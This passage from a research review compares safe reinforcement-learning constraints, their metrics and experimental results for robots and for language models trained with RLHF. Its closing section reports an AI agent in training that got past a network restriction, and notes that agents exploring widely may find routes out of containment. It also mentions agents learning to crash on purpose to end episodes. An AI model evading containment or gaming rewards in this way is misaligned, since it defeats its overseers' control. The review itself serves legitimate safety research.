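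This conversion is conservative. The method caps the cost of a single step at 7. If the network classifies every trajectory with certainty, so that each bad one contains one step with a cost of 7 and the good ones have zero cost, the limit allows only 0.105 / 7 = 1.5% of trajectories to be bad, although the designer was willing to accept 10%. If the network instead assigns each bad trajectory a 10% probability of being acceptable, the limit allows 4.6%. The agent may therefore take less risk as the network gets better at recognising violations.

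Low and colleagues compared TraCeS with RLSF on simulated robots. A trajectory was acceptable if its total cost was at most 25, which RLSF knew and TraCeS did not. These are four of the eight tasks in their main comparison, each with average reward first and average cost second:

| Task | RLSF | TraCeS | Labelled trajectories, RLSF | Labelled trajectories, TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, circle 1 | 41.9; 1.6 | 43.2; 16.2 | 3,244 | 5,830 |
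| Car, circle 1 | 14.3; 33.8 | 17.4; 11.3 | 7,479 | 4,005 |
| Ant | 2,221; 5.8 | 2,885; 19.5 | 9,036 | 4,657 |
| Walker | 2,798; 0.3 | 2,211; 24.1 | 15,227 | 5,735 |

TraCeS kept its average cost below the limit of 25 in all eight tasks and earned more reward than RLSF in six. A simpler learner that, like TraCeS, knew neither the costs nor the limit exceeded 25 in five tasks. RLSF's average cost was less than half the limit in five tasks, which fits its tendency to overestimate costs. In the walker task, however, RLSF earned more reward than TraCeS with an average cost near zero.

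These averages don't show whether 90% of trajectories were acceptable. The walker's average cost was 24.1 against a limit of 25, so a large share of its episodes could have exceeded the limit. A small test came closer to measuring the stated goal. A person labelled 100 trajectories per training run by whether a simulated runner fell within 150 steps, and TraCeS had a higher share of acceptable episodes than RLSF.

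Both methods need the agent to produce bad trajectories before anyone can label them, so neither makes early training safe. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) avoids new violations by learning entirely from recorded episodes. Each episode has a single label for whether a safety monitor stopped it, and the method spreads that label over the earlier steps as estimated costs before it trains a policy. The agent does not explore, so if a harmless action happens to appear mostly in stopped episodes, the agent cannot try it again to learn that it is harmless.

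## What do experiments show when constraints are compared in the same environment?

Papers usually test a new method against several older ones in a shared environment. The ranking depends on how the experimenters measure safety.

### Five measures of unsafe exploration

The most common measure is the final cost, the average total cost of an episode after training. Ray and colleagues recommended also reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps. Other measures count the episodes that exceeded the limit or give the cost of the worst episode. *CSPO* (2026), for example, reports the number of violations and how long training took to produce a safe policy.

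Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, add the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps as a metric. They argue that one long unsafe period does more harm than a few brief ones, and that the agent learns more about where the boundary lies from the brief ones.

Suppose three agents each train for ten episodes of 50 steps, with a limit of five unsafe steps per episode. Agent A takes 40 unsafe steps in a row in its first episode and none afterwards. Agent B takes four separate unsafe steps in every episode. Agent C has two runs of four unsafe steps in each of its first five episodes and none later.

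| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the last episode | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Cost rate | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Episodes over the limit | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Cost of the worst episode | 40 | 4 | 8 |
| Longest unsafe run | 40 | 1 | 4 |

All three agents have the same cost rate. B is the only one that never exceeds the limit, but also the only one that still takes unsafe steps at the end.

Eckel and colleagues divide the longest run in each episode by the episode's length, so A's first episode scores 40/50 = 0.8. They keep the highest score from each batch of episodes the learner collects, then average the highest 10% of these scores within each third of training.

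This calculation puts learners that use only data from their latest policy at a disadvantage, because they collected ten or more episodes per batch, while learners that reuse old data collected one. The highest of ten scores is usually higher than a single score. If episodes are independent, the result for a batch of ten reflects roughly the worst 1% of episodes instead of the worst 10%.

### Short crossings and long stays in Circle2D

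Eckel and colleagues tried the measure in Circle2D, a small simulated environment they created. The agent starts to the right of a circular danger zone and earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre, which lies inside the zone. The best safe position is at the end of a corridor that cuts into the zone from the left, so the agent has to go around the zone to reach it. Each unsafe step adds a cost of 1, an episode has 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5.

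These results are for level 1, where the agent can pass through the zone, and are averaged over three independent training runs (seeds). The two TRPO-type learners at the top use only data from the latest policy. The others build on soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data.

| Learner | Final cost | Cost rate | Longest run, first third | Longest run, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 9.39 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
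| Constrained policy optimization | 6.98 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3.32 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| SAC with a barrier penalty | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| WCSAC | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

SAC-Lagrangian ends with about a third of TRPO-Lagrangian's cost and meets the limit. But its unsafe runs are longer in every part of training, lasting about 21 steps in the last third, compared with 11 for TRPO-Lagrangian. The difference in batch size cannot explain this, since it puts TRPO-Lagrangian at a disadvantage.

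By the time TRPO-Lagrangian's runs are short, it drives straight through the zone to the corridor, which takes only a few steps. It repeats this crossing episode after episode, so its cost stays well above the limit. Short runs therefore don't show that an agent explores safely, and Eckel and colleagues recommend reading run length and cost together. If the runs are short and stable while the cost stays constant above the limit, the agent has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy.

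The same zone is solid on level 0. Moving into it has no effect but still costs 1. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rate is 0.11 there, less than half its rate on level 1, but its longest runs in the last third rise from 0.22 to 0.69, probably because the agent keeps pushing against the wall. Both levels use the same constraint and algorithm, so this reversal comes entirely from what happens at the boundary.

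On level 3, constrained policy optimization and WCSAC have the same cost rate, 0.11. Eckel and colleagues judge constrained policy optimization safer because its runs in the last third are much shorter (0.20 against 0.50). But its final cost, 8.28, is over the limit, while WCSAC's is 0.01. Which is safer depends on whether a designer worries more about rare long stays or frequent short ones.

### Limiting the average or the worst half

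Eckel and colleagues describe WCSAC as SAC-Lagrangian with the expected cost replaced by CVaR, here the average cost of the worst half of episodes. The two learners therefore differ in little besides the constraint.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian: cost rate; reward | WCSAC: cost rate; reward |
|---|---|---|
| Circle2D, level 0 | 0.11; −14.5 | 0.08; −19.0 |
| Circle2D, level 1 | 0.20; −13.7 | 0.07; −18.1 |
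| Circle2D, level 2 | 0.20; −7.5 | 0.16; −11.6 |
| Circle2D, level 3 | 0.19; −14.1 | 0.11; −15.4 |
| Point, circle | 0.33; 57.5 | 0.18; 1.3 |
| Point, goal | 0.06; 25.7 | 0.16; −5.1 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 0.72; 1,218 | 0.19; 458 |

The stricter constraint reduced unsafe exploration in six of the seven tasks and reward in all of them. In Circle2D, WCSAC usually settled for a safe position that it found early and never reached the corridor. This fits the theory that a stricter constraint leads to more cautious exploration, but the support is weak because there were only three seeds. In the last three tasks, from Safety-Gymnasium (a successor to Safety Gym), both learners also finished well over the limit of 25, so those results compare policies that failed to satisfy their constraints.

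### A strict budget in PointGoal and CarGoal

Wachi and colleagues compared expected-cost limits with budgets that must hold in every episode. They used two Safety Gym tasks, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, in which a simple robot or a car has to reach goals among hazards. Each unsafe step cost 1, and the budget was 20. They kept the obstacles in the same places in every episode to ensure that a safe solution existed, which also made safety easier to learn. They ran each method with five seeds.

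| Method | Limit | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | None | Over 20 during and after training | High |
| TRPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization | Expected cost | Over 20 during and after training, especially early on | High |
| Sauté | Cost of every episode | Much safer, but some episodes over 20 | Dropped sharply during training |
| MASE | Cost of every episode | No episode over 20 | Better than Sauté with less data |

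MASE's safety eventually lowered its reward. In a longer test on CarGoal1, its final policy earned less than every other method's, although the others exceeded the budget in most episodes. Wachi and colleagues still call MASE's policy near-optimal, but their theorem about reward covers a different version of the algorithm. The comparison of worst episodes also favours Sauté and MASE, because an expected-cost limit allows some episodes to exceed 20.

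In this test, MASE's check of each action let the agent run into hazards freely at first. No step can have a cost above 1, so by the algorithm's definition every action passes as long as at least 1 unit of the budget remains. Once the budget was nearly gone, the check allowed only actions that were almost certainly harmless, and if there were none, the emergency stop ended the episode.

MASE used its emergency stop in 154 of 500 episodes on PointGoal1 and 397 of 500 on CarGoal1. In the last 100 episodes, it still used the stop 24 times on PointGoal1 and 46 times on CarGoal1, so the car had not learned to do without it. Wachi and colleagues suspect that these stops explain the lower reward, because they cut exploration short whenever the cost estimate was too uncertain. Stops are no trouble in a simulator, but someone would have to drive a real car back to the start in nearly half of those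 last episodes. MASE was the only method in the table with an emergency stop, so the results don't show how much of its safety came from the strict budget alone.

### Limiting the worst step

A step-wise limit amounts to a separate constraint for every step, which is hard to enforce in long episodes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limit the expected highest cost in an episode. The agent keeps a record M of the highest cost so far, and each step adds only the amount by which its own cost exceeds M:

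D = max(0, c − M)

If the costs are 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the additions are 0, 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0. Their sum is 0.5, the highest cost. Because the highest cost is now a sum over steps, an algorithm like constrained policy optimization can limit it.

Zhao and colleagues treat this limit as equivalent to limiting the expected cost of every step, but it is stricter. Suppose an episode has two steps, and one of them, chosen at random, costs 1 while the other costs 0. Each step has an expected cost of 0.5, but the highest cost in the episode is always 1.

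They tested the method, SCPO, on 14 navigation tasks with simulated robots. The robots could enter hazards, but pillars were solid. All the methods in this table used the same kind of policy update, and the constrained ones had a cost limit of zero. The numbers are average episode costs at the end of training:

| Task | No constraint | Lagrangian | Constrained policy optimization | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
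| Point robot, 8 hazards | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 3.48 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Ant robot, 8 hazards | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Drone, 8 hazards | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

SCPO had the lowest cost in four of the tasks and gave up little reward in them. The largest loss was with the pillars, where its reward was 2.42, compared with 2.64 for constrained policy optimization. But in a drone task with a single hazard, a safety layer had a cost of 0.004, compared with 0.042 for SCPO.

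These results show little about how the two kinds of constraint differ in what they permit. Costs here are never negative, so with a limit of zero, constraints on the expected total cost and on the expected highest cost permit exactly the same policies, those that never incur any cost. The learners therefore had the same target, and SCPO got closer to it. With a limit above zero, the two constraints would have permitted different policies.

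SCPO also benefited from a change to its training data. Once an episode's highest cost has occurred, all later additions to that maximum are zero, so Zhao and colleagues removed many of the zeros to balance the data. Without this step, costs on a drone task were higher. Each method was run with only two seeds, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

On the humanoid task, SCPO had the lowest cost rate but a higher cost per episode than several other methods. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its longer, more cautious routes. For example, a cost of 0.002 per step adds up to 2 over 1,000 steps, while 0.005 per step adds up to 1.5 over 300. The two measures also cover different periods, because the cost rate includes all of training.

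SCPO's guarantee holds only on average. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims for a limit that holds with high probability. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) adds a filter that corrects unsafe actions during training and counts the prevented violations as "imaginary" costs. The agent learns to avoid proposing unsafe actions and can act without the filter after training.

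### Eight methods on 24 tasks

The broadest recent comparison is by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of fast simulated environments. They trained eight methods, most of which build on PPO, on eight tasks with three levels of difficulty each, using ten seeds and runs of 500 million steps. A final policy counted as safe if its average cost over 128 episodes was below 25. The last column gives the number of tasks in which each method earned the most reward among the safe methods.

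| Method | Safe, out of 24 | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 3 | 2 |
| Fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
| Lagrangian with a more responsive penalty (PID) | 19 | 1 |
| Sauté | 6 | 1 |
| P3O, a penalty that grows after violations | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS, which limits each policy update | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO, which switches between improving reward and reducing cost | 14 | 3 |

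Sauté has the strictest constraint in the table but was safe less often than any other method that took cost into account. A policy that keeps cost below 25 in every episode also keeps the average below 25, so the Sauté agent violated its own constraint in most tasks. Tomilin and colleagues report that it behaved much like unconstrained PPO except in two groups of tasks. A penalty too small relative to the rewards would have this effect. In the tests by Wachi and colleagues, Sauté was much safer than the expected-cost methods, so its safety seems to depend heavily on the task and the implementation.

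Final results also don't show large differences between methods during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured the average amount by which cost exceeded the budget over all of training, divided by the budget. If a policy's cost is 50 for half of training and stays within its budget of 25 for the rest, the result is 0.5. They compared four methods on the easiest level. P3O learned fastest on average but exceeded the budget by the most in all but one task. When a humanoid had to keep below a speed limit, P3O's average excess was larger than the budget itself. Three of the four methods exceeded the budget during training on this task, although all four met it at the end.

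### Tight and loose thresholds

To test the effect of the threshold alone, Tomilin and colleagues trained the Lagrangian learner with budgets of 15, 25 and 35 and kept everything else the same. Its final cost followed the budget in every task. Reducing the budget from 25 to 15 lowered the reward much more than increasing it from 25 to 35 raised the reward. One possible explanation is that the agent uses its budget first on the violations that earn the most, so each extra unit adds less reward.

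A threshold has no effect if the agent would stay below it anyway. In two of the tasks on the easiest level, even unconstrained PPO ended within the budget of 25, so any differences between methods on those tasks came from how well they learned the task.

The results also depend on whether the safety threshold can change. Wachi and colleagues ran MASE and SNO-MDP, the earlier two-phase method, in 100 random grid worlds. With a fixed threshold, both earned the same reward without any violations. With a threshold that changed over time, SNO-MDP violated the constraint in 87 episodes, while MASE had no violations and earned 2.4 times as much reward. SNO-MDP assumes a square it has certified stays safe, which is no longer true once the threshold can drop.

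### A cost that grows with danger

A binary cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one, so the agent gets no warning before it enters an unsafe state. A graded cost can start at the boundary of the unsafe region or before it, and these two choices have opposite effects on exploration.

In Zhao and colleagues' hazards, the cost of each step equals the robot's depth inside the boundary. Suppose a hazard has a radius of 0.3 metres and the budget is 1. The robot can take 20 steps at a depth of 0.05 metres, but only three at the centre. With a binary cost of 1 per step, it could take only one step inside, at any depth. The graded cost therefore lets the robot explore more near the edge.

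Mestres and colleagues used a smoothed cost that starts before the robot reaches an obstacle's boundary, so passing close to an obstacle without touching it still uses up some of the robot's budget. The robot gets a warning before it collides, but it may also avoid safe places worth visiting.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, SCPO reduced the point robot's cost by 72% to 74% compared with no constraint when there were four or eight hazards, which have a graded cost. With four or eight pillars, the reduction was 93% to 99%. Pillars have a binary cost, so brushing against one costs as much as driving straight into it. The larger reduction doesn't show that binary costs are easier to learn from, because the pillars, unlike the hazards, were also solid.

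### Ending the episode at a violation

Ending an episode at the first violation prevents further damage, but it also prevents the agent from learning what happens after that point. Wachi and colleagues compared MASE, which stops before a violation, with ET-MDP, which stops immediately after one. The two methods had similar average reward and average cost throughout training, but ET-MDP violated the constraint in most episodes and MASE in none. Average cost can easily hide this difference because an episode that ends just above the budget has almost the same cost as one that ends just below it.

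Episodes that end early can also make an agent look safer than it is. In the hopper task, a one-legged robot has to stay below a speed limit, and the episode ends if it falls. During the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had lower costs per episode than SAC with a barrier penalty, but its episodes were also much shorter. By Eckel and colleagues' measure, which corrects for length, TRPO-Lagrangian was more dangerous, at 0.85 against 0.76. But this correction can overstate the danger of short episodes. An episode with 17 unsafe steps out of 20 scores 0.85, which is higher than the 0.76 for an episode with 760 unsafe steps out of 1,000.

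An agent that loses reward at every step may learn to crash on purpose to end the episode early, unless the designer adds a penalty for crashing.

### Discounting late costs

With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost at step 1,000 counts for about 0.00004 of its full amount. Suppose the discounted budget is 20 and each unsafe step costs 1. An agent that is unsafe from the start uses up the budget in 22 steps. But if only every fifth step is unsafe, it can continue for all 1,000 steps and take 200 unsafe steps, with a discounted total of about 19.6.

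Discounting also loosens a limit on the probability of a violation, as in the humanoid example from Mestres and colleagues. When the discount factor γ is close to 1, halving 1 − γ roughly halves the amount by which that probability can exceed the limit.

Eckel and colleagues, Wachi and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues all used a discount factor of 0.99, so their experiments don't show how changing it would affect exploration. Discounting may still have influenced SCPO's results, because SCPO doesn't discount its highest cost, while the expected-cost methods it was compared with discount their totals. A collision at step 500 counts in full for SCPO but at only 0.7% of its cost in a discounted total. Tomilin and colleagues define their constraint with discounted cost but judge safety by undiscounted cost, so an agent could satisfy the constraint and still be judged unsafe.

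### How much of the difference comes from the constraint?

Only two of these comparisons come close to changing the constraint alone: WCSAC against SAC-Lagrangian, and the Lagrangian learner with three different budgets. The others also changed the algorithm, the agent's prior knowledge or its ability to reset the environment.

The choice of algorithm can strongly affect results even when the constraint stays the same. Tomilin and colleagues combined the Lagrangian method with both PPO and SAC and gave each a cost budget of 25. When a humanoid had to walk under a low ceiling, the SAC version earned a reward of 4,988 and the PPO version 2,719. On two other tasks, the SAC version's cost was only 5.4 and 0.4, while the PPO version used most of its budget and earned more reward. A setting unrelated to safety can also reverse a ranking. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced how far PPO may change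 its policy in one update, the scores of three methods on a block-pushing task rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, overtaking FOCOPS.

Prior knowledge is harder to equalise, because some constraints require more of it than others. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that methods for step-wise safety after training often need very little prior knowledge, while methods that are safe during training usually assume known or stable dynamics or a safe controller. An earlier survey by Zhao and colleagues notes that methods that are safe during training also tend to be more conservative, because they can explore only a limited part of the state space. If such a method has fewer violations and earns less reward, the reason may be its constraint, its extra prior knowledge or both.

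Chance differences between training runs add further uncertainty. Tomilin and colleagues trained their methods with 20 seeds on the easiest level and calculated how precise the results would have been with fewer. The margin of error averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds agreed so closely by chance that the margin looked smaller than with 20. These percentages would differ in other environments, but Zhao and colleagues used two seeds, Eckel and colleagues three, and Wachi and colleagues five.

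## Do these differences appear when the learner is a language model?

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgments of the models' answers. RLHF fits the same scheme as the robot tasks. The prompt is the starting state. Each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the new state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The finished answer is the trajectory.

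Nobody has a formula for helpfulness, so a second neural network, the reward model, learns to score answers from human comparisons. If R(y) and R(z) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the reward model assumes that

P(people prefer y to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(z) − R(y)))

The language model receives a score only at the end of an answer, so the training algorithm has to work out which tokens contributed to it. Training usually also includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour, which limits exploration even without a safety constraint.

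### A learned cost that can be negative

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a separate cost model for harm. Annotators marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and ranked answers by harmlessness. The cost model learns from both judgments, and a cost of zero marks the border between safe and harmful. The estimated probability of harm at cost C is 1 / (1 + e^(−C)), which is 50% at C = 0, 99.3% at C = 5 and 0.005% at C = −10.

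Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average over prompts and answers instead:

E[ C(x, y) ] + d ≤ 0

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and a larger d makes the constraint stricter. They enforced it with the Lagrangian method.

### How a safe answer can pay for a harmful one

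Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, show the weakness of this average with two prompts, one asking how to boil an egg and the other how to break into a house. If the answers cost −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the constraint with d = 0 even though the second answer is almost certainly harmful. They call this safety compensation. Setting d = 3 would rule out this pair of answers, but the model could satisfy the constraint again by lowering the first cost to −11.

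Lowering an answer's cost from −5 to −10 reduces the estimated probability of harm from 0.7% to 0.005%, which makes little practical difference. But when costs are averaged, this reduction offsets raising another answer's cost from 0 to 5, which increases the estimated probability from 50% to 99.3%.

In the robot tasks, a harmless step had a cost of zero, so it could lower the average cost but not offset the cost of a harmful step. A limit of zero therefore ruled out every step with a positive cost. For the language model, harmless answers can have negative costs that offset the positive costs of harmful ones, so a limit of zero still lets it try any answer.

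Safe RLHF nevertheless cut Alpaca-7B's share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human annotators. Dai and colleagues trained this small chat model in three rounds. Before the second and third, researchers looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set. In a separate comparison, none of seven fixed penalty weights balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable one.

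The constraint also depends on the accuracy of the cost model. On test data, the cost model classified 96% of answers correctly in the first round but about 85% in the next two. A policy can therefore satisfy the constraint partly by giving harmful answers that the cost model misclassifies as harmless.

Later methods changed the constraint or how they enforced it. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) builds on a technique that trains directly on recorded comparisons, so the model has little need to explore. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the Lagrangian scheme to models that handle images as well as text, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD, which constrains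 the whole distribution of costs. Its own method leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward and cost while the model writes its answer.

### Requiring every answer to be safe

Rectified policy optimization (RePO), by Peng and colleagues, returns to the constraint that every answer to every prompt must have a cost of at most zero. It replaces each cost C with max(0, C) and requires the average of these values to be zero. In the two-prompt example, the values are 0 and 5, so the average is 2.5, and making the first answer safer cannot reduce it.

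During training, RePO separates the answers in each batch by their safety cost. The model learns only to be more helpful from answers with a cost of zero or less, which count as safe. It learns from the others to increase R − λC, where R is the helpfulness reward and C is the cost. The weight λ rises whenever a batch contains unsafe answers and never falls. Training doesn't reward the model for making a safe answer even safer, which reduces the incentive to become overcautious.

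RePO specifies an almost-sure constraint but enforces a looser one. Peng and colleagues prove that their formula is equivalent to the almost-sure constraint if λ can grow without limit, but their experiments capped λ at 15 for one model and 80 for another. As with Sauté's finite penalty, the model can therefore still gain by giving a slightly unsafe answer if it is helpful enough. A language model that picks its tokens at random also normally gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, so it cannot meet the almost-sure constraint exactly.

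To test for compensation directly, Peng and colleagues chose training prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below zero, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Safe RLHF did not make the model any safer on these prompts, but RePO did. At the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with a few with RePO. The team repeated the training five times.

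They also compared final models, including ones trained with SACPO, which limits average cost but learns from recorded comparisons:

| Model and method | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4o | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | 6.24 | 44% | 24% | – |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −8.32 | 81% | 60% | −0.19 |
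| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 42% | 22% | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, SACPO | 4.12 | 54% | 25% | +2.90 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% | +0.16 |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was well below the limit, yet 23% of its answers were unsafe. RePO produced the highest share of safe answers according to both the cost model and GPT-4o, without reducing reward. The cost model was also used to guide training, so GPT-4o's ratings are more independent. However, the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable, because GPT-4o rated answers to different prompts, many of them malicious.

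Peng and colleagues' comparison with Safe RLHF varies more than the constraint, although they treat it as a test of the constraint alone. They downloaded the Alpaca version of Safe RLHF already trained, and they trained the Llama version with a lower learning rate than RePO. RePO's penalty weight also cannot fall, so a heavier penalty may explain part of its advantage. The experiment that started with a safe average is better evidence of compensation.

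RePO doesn't make training itself safe, because the model has to write unsafe answers before it can learn to avoid them.

### Keeping every trial policy within the limit

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the constraint to every policy the model runs during training, arguing that people may evaluate, inspect or even deploy a model before training ends. Each policy's average harmlessness score, where higher is safer, must exceed a required minimum. The margin is the average score minus that minimum.

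Their method, ZO-LBPG, repeats three steps:

1. The current policy answers a batch of prompts, and evaluators judge whether each answer is acceptable. The method estimates the margin from their judgments and subtracts an allowance for error.
2. The method makes many small random changes to the policy's parameters. Evaluators compare an answer from each changed policy with the original policy's answer to the same prompt, which shows which changes improve helpfulness or harmlessness. "Zeroth-order" refers to this way of finding a direction by trial.
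3. The method updates the parameters to increase average reward + η · log(margin).

The logarithm acts as a barrier because it gives harmlessness a weight of η divided by the margin. With η = 0.05, the weight is 0.1 at a margin of 0.5, 1 at 0.05 and 10 at 0.005. Unlike the Lagrangian weight, it rises before the policy exceeds the limit. The method also limits each update to at most half the margin, much as a control barrier function limits how far a robot can move towards a wall in each step.

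Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy stays within its constraints, including the randomly changed ones. The main assumptions are:

- Training starts from a policy with a known positive margin.
- The evaluators' judgments follow a known formula that links the hidden scores to their choices.
- Small changes in the parameters change the policy's behaviour smoothly, with known limits on how fast.
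- Wherever some margins are nearly used up, a small change in the parameters exists that would increase all of them at once.
- The designer controls the random numbers used to generate answers, so that both answers in a comparison can use the same ones.

The third assumption plays the same role as the constant L in the rover example. The proof that the final policy earns nearly the best possible reward requires further assumptions.

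The constraint is still an average over prompts, so a harmless answer can offset a harmful one. The language-model test scored harmlessness from 0 to 5 and required an average of at least 2.25. The answers with costs of −10 and 5 score about 4.7 and 0.4, which average 2.6, so the policy passes. RePO has the stricter constraint, but ZO-LBPG has the stronger guarantee during training.

### How ZO-LBPG performed on a language model

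Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters. They left the model itself unchanged and trained an added component with only eight parameters. A program generated the human judgments from the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had trained. The comparison method, ZPGPD-HF, adjusts a penalty weight much as the Lagrangian method does. Each of these two methods ran three times for 300 updates, and the unconstrained learner ran once:

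| Method | Policies with a negative estimated margin | Lowest estimated margin | Helpfulness late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.025 | 2.74 |
| ZPGPD-HF | 43.5% | −0.512 | 2.94 |
| No constraint | 91.7% | −1.029 | 3.52 |

Helpfulness started at 2.39, so ZO-LBPG improved it while staying much safer than ZPGPD-HF. But the estimated margins had a standard error of about 0.05, so the lowest estimate, 0.025, doesn't rule out a small violation. The evidence about the randomly changed policies is weaker still, because each generated only one answer and the experiment averaged their margins across 512 policies at a time.

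The theorem also guarantees nothing for these runs. It bounds the probability of at least one violation by δ times the number of updates, which is 30 for δ = 0.1 and 300 updates. To guarantee safety for a whole run with 95% probability, δ would have to be about 0.00017, which would make the margin's error allowance about 60% larger. The policy would then probably settle further from the limit and be less helpful.

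The number of judgments is a more serious obstacle. With 256 simulated evaluators per question, each update used about 524,000 judgments, and a full run used 157 million. One term in the theoretical requirement grows with the fifth power of the number of trainable parameters, so going from 8 parameters to 80 would multiply that term by 100,000.

In an artificial problem with six states, three actions and three constraints, ZO-LBPG never violated a constraint in ten runs of 2,000 updates at either of two noise levels. About two-thirds of ZPGPD-HF's policies violated a constraint. At the lower noise level, ZO-LBPG's final reward was 0.58 below the best possible value of 5.31, while ZPGPD-HF's was 0.08 below it.

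### When a language model can use tools

A harmful answer does little damage if nobody outside the training process reads it. But an agent that can run programs or send requests may affect real systems while it is still learning, so its constraint has to hold throughout training. Designers usually specify a permitted scope, which lists the systems the agent may use and what it may do there. For example, it may edit files in one folder and search a stored copy of the web, but not contact any outside computer. The ban on outside contact is a state constraint with a limit of zero, where every contact counts as an unsafe state.

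Designers usually enforce an agent's scope through containment, such as isolated computers and network restrictions, because a penalty in the reward comes only after the agent has tried to leave. Like a shield, containment can fail if the designer overlooks a route out. An agent that explores widely may find such a route, especially if leaving the scope helps it complete its task.

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past a network restriction, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI said the reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour. By its account, the designers had specified the constraint correctly but failed to enforce it. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

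OpenAI then paused all training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found other weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

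Stricter containment also limits what an agent can learn. An agent that sees only stored web pages cannot learn how a live website responds to a submitted form or a mistake. A designer could add simulated websites, but the agent would learn any errors in the simulation.
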